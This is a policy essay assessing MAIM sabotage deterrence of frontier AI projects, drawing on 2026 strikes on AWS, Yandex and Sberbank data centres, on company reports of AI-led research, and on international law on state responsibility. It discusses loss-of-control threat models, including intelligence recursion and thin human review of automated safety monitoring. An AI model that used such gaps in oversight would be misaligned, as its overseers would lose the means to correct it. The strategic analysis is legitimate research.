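Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect frightened states to consider sabotage anyway, and they want to make it less chaotic through communication and transparency. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the threats would deter anyone, because a threat tied to a particular activity works only if the state making it can detect that activity.

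A rival state would learn less from good espionage than it might hope. METR had Anthropic's permission, 11 weeks and access to the company's researchers, yet it still ended up with a range of 1.3 to 3, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. A foreign agency with stolen files would be unlikely to do better.

The range matters a great deal to a rival. Suppose a country is six months behind Anthropic and keeps improving at Anthropic's old pace. If Anthropic now moves at 1.3 times that pace, the gap after a year grows to about 10 months of progress at the old pace. If Anthropic moves twice as fast, the gap is 18 months, and at three times it is 30. A rival might wait if it expected a 10-month gap but treat a 30-month gap as an emergency, and METR's evidence is consistent with both.

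### Whether recursion is a usable redline

Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, only small steps that never clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think an inexact redline can still deter, just as legal terms such as "reasonable" constrain people without a precise definition. They add that talks between governments could make the redline clearer over time.

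One weakness of the legal comparison is that a court decides what was reasonable after the event, with evidence from both sides, while a rival state would be judging a project in progress on partial evidence. People can study earlier court rulings, but there are no earlier cases of this kind. The company would also have to guess what a foreign government meant by a warning addressed to the company's own government.

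Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is intelligence recursion, which they consider a clear enough line to use. David Abecassis worries that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article also argues that a recursion would probably take months and that others would be able to notice and disrupt it.

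Company reports from 2026 allow a partial test. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at the collaborating or leading level, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

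So Anthropic had not started a recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. But it already had a huge fleet of AIs working on the next generation, which is part of what Hendrycks and Khoja describe as the clear case. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined 10,000 copies in their illustration, though each of theirs was a far better researcher. The remaining part of the redline, the absence of humans, is the hardest for an outsider to observe. If a supervisor who used to check every step began to glance at the results instead, an outsider would see no change. In Anthropic's safety monitoring, Mint reports, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a human.

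A second difficulty is that the redline concerns autonomy, while a rival that fears falling behind cares about speed. METR found that Anthropic's research was advancing mainly through AI assistance to people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. A company could therefore build a large lead without crossing the redline. A rival that mainly fears a loss of control is right to watch autonomy, but one that fears domination also needs a limit on speed, which is harder to define.

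Anthropic's index can't provide that limit. Suppose the 26 percent of work that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of the researchers' time, and Claude now does it instantly. People would still have to do the other 74 percent, so research overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude was producing so much code.

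OpenAI's claims are harder still to use. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also published an update on automating research in early September. OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. A system that works under human direction falls short of a recursion, but nobody outside OpenAI can say where it would fall on Anthropic's scale. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself concedes the industry has no standard method for such measurements.

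Even a company with all the data can find it hard to tell whether it has crossed its own redlines, so a foreign government would struggle to do so from outside. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably crossed it. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would report in the coming weeks on where it stood.

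### Whether to believe the companies

Some of the evidence companies publish is weak even if they are honest. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer the speed of research from output figures that Anthropic published, but some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

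Whether the acceleration will last is also uncertain. On Anthropic's benchmark index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

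Companies also have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and investors would like to hear that AI is speeding up its research. A regulator would take the same claim as an admission of danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was also urging the whole industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid progress supported his case.

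Anthropic said in its public risk report of August that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report, where it considered it plausible that research had sped up by more than a factor of 2. METR, which read both versions, said the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since its private central estimate was still just below 2 and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. But a rival that relied on the public version would have underestimated how much acceleration Anthropic considered plausible.

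Outside reviewers help a rival state less than their access would suggest. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report also relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In November, Anthropic removed from its published assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, since a foreign government is among those who would most want to use the details to copy Anthropic,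 but without them it also can't check how fast Anthropic is moving.

A rival can still learn something from company figures by looking at changes rather than exact levels. A jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is hard to explain by optimistic scoring alone. A rival could even try to check the jump, because Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, the kind of material that spies try to steal. But publication is voluntary. If a rival threatened to sabotage any company above a certain score, companies would have a reason to score themselves lower or stop publishing.

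### The two errors

A rival that misreads a company can sabotage an ordinary commercial project or miss a dangerous one. In Arnold's examples, American officials might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service, or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence first.

Private ownership makes needless sabotage more likely. Companies expand to serve customers and talk up their progress to raise money, and either can look like a bid for dominance. Their own government may know too little about their research to reassure a worried rival. Having more companies to watch also raises the risk of error. If a rival watches 12 companies, each with one ordinary project, and has a 5 percent chance each year of mistaking any one project for a recursion, it has a 46 percent chance of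 at least one false alarm a year.

Most alarms would also be false if recursions were rare. Suppose each company has a 1 percent chance of starting a recursion in a given year, and the rival would notice 80 percent of recursions. With the same 5 percent rate of false alarms, only about one alarm in seven would be real. A rival should still act on such an alarm if it thinks missing a recursion would be more than about six times as bad as a needless attack. A government that fears domination could easily think this about covert sabotage, which would do it little harm, but probably not about a missile strike that might start a war. Companies doing nothing unusual would therefore probably suffer a good deal of mild sabotage.

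Deterrence weakens if a rival often mistakes ordinary projects for recursions, because restraint then protects a company less. Suppose a company has an 80 percent chance of triggering an alarm if it starts a recursion and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. Restraint lowers its risk by 75 percentage points. If the rival becomes nervous and accepts weaker evidence, it might catch 95 percent of recursions but also attack 40 percent of ordinary projects. Restraint would then lower the company's risk by only 55 points. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, which would help a rival tell the two kinds of project apart. Arnold is not optimistic that either Washington or Beijing would do so accurately and in time.

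Private ownership also makes a dangerous project easier to miss. A government programme needs a budget and orders from officials, so foreign spies know whom to watch. A company can change how it does research without telling its government, and spying on the government would then not reveal the change. But companies publish more than a weapons laboratory does, and most protect their secrets less well. A rival watching American companies is therefore likely to have plenty of information but struggle to interpret it.

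Published information also arrives late. Anthropic released its August index in mid-September, and METR's assessment of October appeared in November. This delay would matter little if a recursion took a year to produce superintelligence, but if it took only weeks, as Abecassis fears, a rival that waited for published evidence would learn of the recursion only after it had finished.

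## Attacks on corporate data centres and how much they stop

Attacks in 2026 give some evidence of what a rival could achieve by striking a project it believes is dangerous. In March Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. In October Ukraine reportedly struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, sometimes called Russia's Google, and then a site that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

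The attacks provide some evidence of how much a strike destroys, how quickly a company recovers and what governments do afterwards. They can't show whether a threat of sabotage would deter a superintelligence project, because both wars were already under way and neither attacker was trying to stop such a project.

### Amazon in the Gulf

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reported that "objects" had hit one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. A day later it said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the Emirates and that another drone had hit close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*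 (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that AWS described structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. According to heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*, only one of the three zones in the Emirates was still working normally.

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was deliberate and meant to identify the role of such data centres "in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The suspicion had some basis, as Fortune reported a week after the strikes that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is unclear whether the damage interrupted any military work.

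Iran's Revolutionary Guard later gave other reasons. It said it struck Amazon's Bahrain site in reprisal for assassinations, and that it had warned it would target American technology companies if the assassinations continued, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In July it claimed another strike, which it described as retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) noted that AWS didn't confirm that attack.

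By then Iran was attacking Amazon to put pressure on the United States, where the company is based. This doesn't seem to have worked, since by Iran's own account the United States bombed the nuclear plant more than four months after the first attacks on Amazon. Nobody knows what the United States would have done without those attacks, but a government at war evidently won't stop fighting because a cloud company is losing data centres.

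In September AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. AWS said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

Amazon's customers did much better. AWS had advised those in Bahrain in March to move, and most had done so by April, when a second zone failed and the whole region became unavailable. Morales observed in Tom's Hardware that the attack Iran claimed in July seems to have had no effect on Amazon's services, because the customers had already left.

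The Emirates, as host state, put out the fires. Reuters later reported that the country was revising a major AI data-centre project and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings. News coverage of the damage describes no separate American reprisal for Amazon's losses, though one would have been hard to distinguish from the war the United States was already fighting with Iran.

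### Yandex and Sberbank in Russia

Russia attacked data centres before Ukraine did. On 23 September drones twice hit a Kyiv conference centre that housed a data centre, which its operator later shut down completely, according to EMPR's *Sberbank Data Center Attack Disrupts Services*. A few days later Russian forces hit the data centre of a Ukrainian telecoms company, and some television channels lost their signal.

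Drones struck Yandex's sites in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. When asked about Sasovo, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia was striking "our data centers" and that Ukraine always responds in kind, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest*. He confirmed the Kaluga strike the next day and called it "our tit-for-tat response", Reuters reported in *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026).

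Reuters also reported that the strikes appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions (*Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions*, published by CNA). Setting those back may well have been a welcome side effect, but Zelensky gave retaliation as the reason. The company's data centre at Sasovo also stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the Russian defence industry, and the plant could have been a target too. Even Sberbank estimates that Russian models trail the world's leaders by up to nine months, so Ukraine had little cause to fear a Russian superintelligence.

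Yandex lost the use of all or large parts of three of its five data centres in less than a week. Sasovo and Vladimir stopped entirely, and several modules failed at Kaluga. The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* reports that the third strike disrupted more than 80 services. According to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, a person familiar with the company's systems had told the news site The Bell that Yandex could cope with losing one data centre, but losing two would be serious and losing three could endanger its core services.

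Yet Yandex restored its key cloud services on 23 October and declared the emergency over on 19 November, six weeks after the first strike, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). It recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The rest was on badly damaged equipment and had no backup on the platform. Engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which usually takes months, as Yandex staff explained in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank's data center for the first time* (2026) estimated that rebuilding the damaged data centres would take longer, perhaps up to six months.

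The effect on AI is harder to establish. Yandex trained its models on three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one in Vladimir. Soon after the strikes, the outlet T-Invariant concluded that all three were out of action indefinitely and that replacing damaged Nvidia chips under Western sanctions would take years. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) repeated the claim. Later that month, Yandex said the machines were undamaged and that it was already installing them at new sites, but gave no restart date, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026).

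Yandex has an obvious interest in reassuring customers and investors. But if its statement is true, strikes on three data centres of a leading Russian AI developer interrupted its training for weeks or months but destroyed none of its main training computers. By Delaney's six-month standard, these strikes might not count as a maiming attack.

A company at the frontier would find it much harder to escape by moving its computers. Yandex's supercomputers date from 2021, and the best of them ranked 101st in the world in June 2026. Yandex could take them apart and truck them to another town. A data centre that fills several warehouses and needs its own power supply could not be moved in a few weeks.

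On 14 October drones hit Sberbank's unfinished data centre at Balakovo, which is due to house Russia's biggest supercomputer from 2027. Sberbank said all its systems were working normally, but users reported trouble with several of its services, including its GigaChat model. Ukrainian authorities did not comment, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia*.

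The Balakovo strike comes closest to the kind of attack that sabotage deterrence relies on, because it threatened computing power that a company would have used later, but it's also the case with the least information. Mediasat puts the project's cost at 30 billion roubles and its completion in 2027, while EMPR gives 122 billion roubles and 2030 and adds that the first phase was already running. It's unclear how long the attack will delay the project, if at all.

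Russia was both the home state and the host state, and it helped its companies rebuild. According to *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026), its digital ministry found reserve sites for Yandex and held talks with the military about protecting data centres. Some lawmakers wanted to move the centres underground. Vedomosti reported that on 2 November President Putin ordered commercial operators to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for a list of services that must survive attacks and internet shutdowns. A decree from August had already allowed the state to take over the running of poorly protected facilities.

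Ukraine, too, was moving digital infrastructure underground. So the governments that responded publicly wanted data centres that are harder to destroy, whereas MAIM depends on them staying vulnerable. No attacker had asked these governments to restrain an AI project, so they had not refused to do so. But after drones burn its largest technology company's servers, a government will probably consider fortifying data centres before it considers arms control.

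### The CNAS report and its headlines

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on competition between the United States and China, discusses attacks meant to stop a rival's AI. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the report as a plan to bomb Chinese data centres. TechRadar covered it under the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

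Stokes makes a milder recommendation, that the government run an exercise to explore when and how it might step in to keep China from building AGI. In the passages the press quoted, he lists what a state that has fallen behind could do. It could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He lists missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option and the one with the most risk of escalation.

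TechRadar's article misreported Stokes's "could" as "should". It also claimed that he treats AGI as inevitable, but he says he makes no judgement about whether or when it will arrive. He assumes, for the sake of analysis, that it is imminent or already exists.

His other conclusions weaken the case for an attack. He argues that building AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. He also doubts that China's AI community is working towards AGI in the way Silicon Valley is. If he's right about both, a strike would risk a war to prevent something that may not be happening and might not be decisive. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, but wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first.

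Still, the headlines aren't baseless. Governments start to take intervention seriously by holding exercises on when and how to intervene, and Beijing would be unwise to ignore one. Stokes also writes about sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", as if the state owned them. An American planner who took part in his exercise would find that the targets belonged to companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and would have to decide which to hit.

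### RAND's games on covert attacks

In both wars, people generally knew who was sending the drones. A covert attack in peacetime would be more confusing. *Infinite Potential*, a 2026 account of a series of RAND games, illustrates this with a scenario in which China exploits American anger about AI safety and about AI taking jobs. The campaign begins with disinformation and escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

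RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, took the roles of the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Note-takers recorded the discussions on a standard form, and RAND then looked for themes that recurred across the games.

The players struggled to tell domestic protest from foreign interference, and took too long to agree on who was responsible and how to respond. They thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without good communication with Washington or much understanding of the systems under attack. RAND recommends that the government learn more about frontier AI development and form partnerships with developers before a crisis.

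Seven short games with volunteers are weak evidence of how a real crisis would go. Nobody played a company, so the games don't show whether an AI developer would stop work. But the trouble with attribution is believable, and it bears on the claim that MAIM works even when the target doesn't know who attacked it. The claim holds if the company knows that somebody is sabotaging it and will keep doing so, but a company that blames local protesters will hire more guards and keep working.

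Confusion also protects the attacker, because a government that can't say who was responsible will find it hard to retaliate. Covert sabotage is therefore less risky than the damage alone would suggest. This confusion makes mild attacks more likely and each one less effective as a warning.

### Four companies instead of one

The damage discussed so far is to one company at a time. A rival that wants to stop American AI would have to stop several, and the calculation quickly becomes unfavourable as their number grows.

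Suppose four companies run leading AI projects, and a rival state's attack on any one of them has an 80 percent chance of disabling it. If each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of disabling all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, which leaves a 59 percent chance that at least one project survives. To have an 80 percent chance of disabling all four, the rival would need a success rate of nearly 95 percent against each.

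A company that survives the attacks can take the leader's place. Suppose each company is two months behind the next, and a successful attack stops a project for a year. If the rival attacks only the leader, it delays the country's best AI by an expected 1.6 months, because there is a 0.8 chance that the attack succeeds and a company two months behind takes the lead. If it attacks all four companies, the expected delay is about 6.4 months, more than three quarters of which comes from the 0.41 chance that every attack succeeds.

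These figures are invented, and they understate how much an attack would achieve if only one company has started an intelligence recursion. Disabling that company stops what the rival most fears, at least until a competitor catches up. But if several companies are close to a recursion, the attack delays it only briefly.

Deterrence also depends on whether companies or the government weigh the risk. Each company faces a 0.8 chance of losing its project. In the earlier two-threshold example, a company with no cover for its losses stopped once that chance passed 0.67, so the threat could persuade all four companies to stop, even though at least one project would probably survive actual attacks. The government has a better than even chance of keeping a frontier project, so it has less reason to restrain the companies than they have to restrain themselves. This reverses the usual problem, but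 only if companies believe in an attack that no rival has yet tried in peacetime.

Independence is a strong assumption because the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power also develop or host other models, so one attack could stop several projects. The table shows how much the answer changes under different assumptions. The chance of disabling any single target is 0.8 unless stated otherwise.

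| Arrangement of the four projects | Chance that all four stop |
|---|---|
| Each is independent | 0.41 |
| Two depend on the same site | 0.51 |
| All four depend on a shared supply that the rival has a 0.5 chance of disabling; if that fails, it attacks each project separately | 0.70 |
| All four depend on the same site | 0.80 |
| Each could continue at a second, independent site | 0.17 |
| The first attack prompts the others to improve their defences, which cuts the success rate against them to 0.6 | 0.17 |

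Cloud companies spread services over several availability zones (AZs) so that a fault in one doesn't stop the others. This helps with a fire or a burst pipe, which usually affects one building, but an attacker can target several. The damage to AWS in Bahrain affected more than one zone and, in the company's words, "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Using several zones there did not protect customers who had kept everything in Bahrain.

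Power is shared differently from chips, because projects that depend on the same power supply would stop together and might restart together. The strikes around Vladimir damaged local substations, but the governor said crews had restored about 80 percent of the electricity in the affected areas by Sunday morning. That interruption was much shorter than the one Yandex suffered. Attacks on power can also do far more harm than the attacker wants. Sberbank's site draws on a nearby nuclear power plant, and serious damage to the plant would have been far worse than the loss of a data centre.

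A shared source of chips barely affects projects that are already running, because installed chips keep working. It mainly affects how long a damaged project takes to recover. Yandex and Sberbank both struggle to buy modern chips, as Sberbank's chief executive acknowledged before the strikes. If drones had destroyed both companies' supercomputers, the two would have had to compete for replacements. Four American companies that lost their data centres at once would also compete for a limited supply of new chips, so each would recover more slowly than if it had been the only one hit.

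An attack on buildings is also less effective against what a company already knows. A trained model is a file, and the company can keep copies elsewhere. Yandex's cloud customers who had used its backup tools lost no data. A developer that had backed up its models would lose time and computing power, but would restart from the last saved one.

### Overseas sites

Amazon is an American company, but its damaged sites were in the Emirates and Bahrain. AI companies are now building abroad on a much larger scale, and Iran has threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the Emirates by name, according to Morales. According to a summary of Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, such sites may attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

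An attacker has good reasons to prefer a company's overseas data centres to those at home. They may be nearer, and striking them doesn't mean striking a great power's territory. Iran, for example, could reach the Gulf with drones far more easily than Virginia. But the attack may achieve less, because a company can run its research at home and use its overseas sites mainly to answer customers' questions. Destroying such a site would take away some revenue without stopping the dangerous project.

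It's also unclear whom the rival should threaten. The Emirates could close a data centre on its own soil or refuse it electricity, but it can't order an American company to stop research in California. Washington may have that power, but it would lose much less from an attack on a data centre in the Gulf than from one at home. In the two-threshold model, a strike abroad is like covert sabotage in that it is fairly likely to happen but too mild to make the home state restrain its companies.

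Host states have one kind of leverage, because they can refuse to host a dangerous project. A small state that hosts an American company's most advanced training run accepts some risk of attack in return for investment, and it may know little about what the company does there. After March the Emirates considered building its next AI project underground, which suggests that it still wants the investment.

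### Whether a home state would strike back

A rival considering an attack on a company has to guess whether the company's government would treat it as an attack on the country. The war in Ukraine suggests that it might. When Zelensky justified the Yandex strikes, he cited Russian attacks on "our data centers", although at least some of them belonged to private companies. Similarly, after Ukraine attacked the warehouses of Russian online retailers, Russia struck those of Ukrainian ones.

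However, the two governments were already sending hundreds of drones at each other, so retaliating for a data centre carried little extra danger. A government at peace would have to decide whether a company's servers were worth a war. Its decision would probably depend on where the servers are and how the attacker damages them.

Stokes's guess that a cyberattack might not bring large-scale retaliation fits the history of cyberattacks between rivals, most of which have led to protests, sanctions or no response. The sanctions and diplomatic consequences that *AI Security Priorities* recommends for attacks on American AI are similarly modest. Missile strikes on home soil would be different. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a response to Stokes in Chinese state media, called even talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and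 noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. It treated an attack on data centres, many of which belong to Chinese companies, as an attack on China. The newspaper doesn't set Chinese policy and risks nothing by expressing outrage, but it would be surprising if Beijing or Washington saw a real attack differently.

Attacks on overseas sites fall between these cases. The host state's territory has been attacked, while the home state has lost only a company's property, unless its citizens were killed. The home state is more likely to respond the more its armed forces use the site. Military use would have given Washington one reason to take the damage to AWS seriously, but it also gave Iran its justification for the attack.

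If a government promised to retaliate for attacks on its companies, a rival would be more reluctant to attack them, but the companies would also be under less pressure to stop. If everyone fully believed the promise, a company could pursue a recursion knowing that its government had promised to fight anyone who tried to prevent it. If the rival doubted the promise and attacked anyway, the government would have to break its word or start a war over a project that it hadn't ordered and might not have known about.

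## Whether a rival would hold a state responsible for its companies

If a company started an intelligence recursion without telling its government, a rival would have to decide whether to treat the project as the company's or the country's. Under international law, the American government would usually not be responsible for what OpenAI builds. But a rival that feels endangered may blame Washington anyway, and sabotage deterrence depends more on whom the rival blames than on who is legally responsible. The law still affects whether other countries would see the sabotage as justified and how the home state could lawfully respond.

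### Two meanings of attribution

When Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", they mean that it doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney use the word in the same sense when they warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and so hide who launched an attack. International lawyers use it for a different question, whether an act counts as a state's own, which Hendrycks and Khoja's remark doesn't address.

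A rival can wreck a data centre without deciding whether the project inside belongs to the company or the state. If fear of sabotage makes the company stop, the rival doesn't need to blame the government. Blame matters more on the indirect route, where the threat works by pressuring the state. In the two-threshold example, the state yielded because it feared open attacks on infrastructure and possible war, and a rival is less likely to make those attacks or risk war against a country it doesn't hold responsible.

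The indirect route also makes it harder for the saboteur to stay anonymous. A rival that wants Washington to stop a company has to tell Washington so, and if the company's computers then fail, the rival will be the first suspect.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The usual starting point is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat most of them as a fair statement of the law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

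The conduct of private citizens and companies isn't normally attributed to the state, but there are exceptions. A state could in theory answer for everything they do, but the Commission's commentary rejects that rule, partly out of respect for the independence of people who act on their own account.

One exception covers companies that exercise public authority under the law. The commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for how the company uses those powers, but not for how it sells tickets. An AI company that decided visa applications for a government might fall under this exception when it refused one, but not when it trained its next model. The exception also doesn't cover selling software to an army.

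Another exception covers conduct that a state instructs, directs or controls. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, interprets control strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. But it did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because it lacked proof that the US had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. Giving an AI company military contracts and tax breaks falls well short of effective control. The Commission says that even state ownership isn't enough by itself, so a rival's belief that Beijing controls China's AI firms would not settle the legal question.

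A state can also adopt private conduct as its own. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The ICJ did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, but it held that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the authorities decided to keep the hostages. Merely praising a company's recursion project probably wouldn't count as adoption, but taking over the project and continuing it would.

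### The duty to prevent harm

A state can also be at fault for failing to stop private conduct that isn't its own. The classic source for this duty, called due diligence, is the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The ICJ never established who laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them, and it had not warned the ships. The Court described a duty not to let territory knowingly be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

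In the same judgment, the Court also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The Court rejected Britain's claim that it had a right to intervene. So the leading case on due diligence also counts against a state that enters another's territory unilaterally to remove a danger.

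A government that doesn't know what a company is doing has a defence under this rule. The Court held that control of territory doesn't prove knowledge, but it allowed a victim to prove knowledge by inference because the victim can't investigate on another state's territory. A rival could remove this defence by telling the home government what it had found. The home government couldn't then claim that its own laws gave it no power to act, since domestic law doesn't excuse a breach of international law.

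States disagree about how far due diligence applies to cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but it called this a voluntary norm. France and the Netherlands regard the duty as binding. Britain has said there isn't enough state practice to establish such a rule, and Israel has expressed similar doubts.

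Even on the French and Dutch view, a company has to do something contrary to another state's rights before its government has a duty to stop it. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign ministry's server might qualify, but training a dangerous model in Virginia probably doesn't if the model affects nobody abroad.

Environmental law may be a better basis for a complaint, because it covers dangerous activities that are otherwise lawful. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that drifted from a private smelter in British Columbia and damaged farms in Washington State. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted separate draft articles on preventing such harm. Under these articles, activities that risk significant physical harm across a border would need the state's approval, and the state would have to assess the risk and consult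 the states likely to be affected.

A rival could argue that an intelligence recursion is this kind of activity, since the effects of a superintelligence beyond human control would cross borders.

That is a fair argument about loss of control, but it doesn't apply to a company that keeps control of its AI and gives its country a dangerous lead. Even where it applies, the Commission's draft articles would entitle a worried neighbour to information and consultation, but not to destroy the smelter.

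### The space-treaty comparison

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. States must also authorise and continually supervise what their companies do there. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow private firms to operate there.

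If AI were covered by a rule like the one governments have accepted for rockets, Beijing could hold Washington responsible for a company's project without showing that Washington had directed it or known about it. Washington would probably know anyway, because it would have had to authorise the project. No treaty sets such a rule for AI, so a rival that blames a home state for everything its companies build is asking for more than governments have agreed to.

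An AI treaty that copied Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would also need a limit on dangerous projects. Lawyers disagree about whether Article VI turns every private act in space into an act of the state or only makes the state answer for keeping private activity within the treaty's rules. On either reading, there must be a rule to break before a state can be held responsible. The Outer Space Treaty contains such rules, including a ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

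### Whether sabotage could be lawful

Building a powerful model doesn't clearly breach any existing international obligation. No treaty forbids a state from developing superintelligence or letting a company try. The International Court of Justice said in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted. It would be odd if the law restricted software more strictly than missiles.

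Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". Rehman and colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. Their reply is reasonable as a claim about who upsets the balance of power, but weak as a claim about present law.

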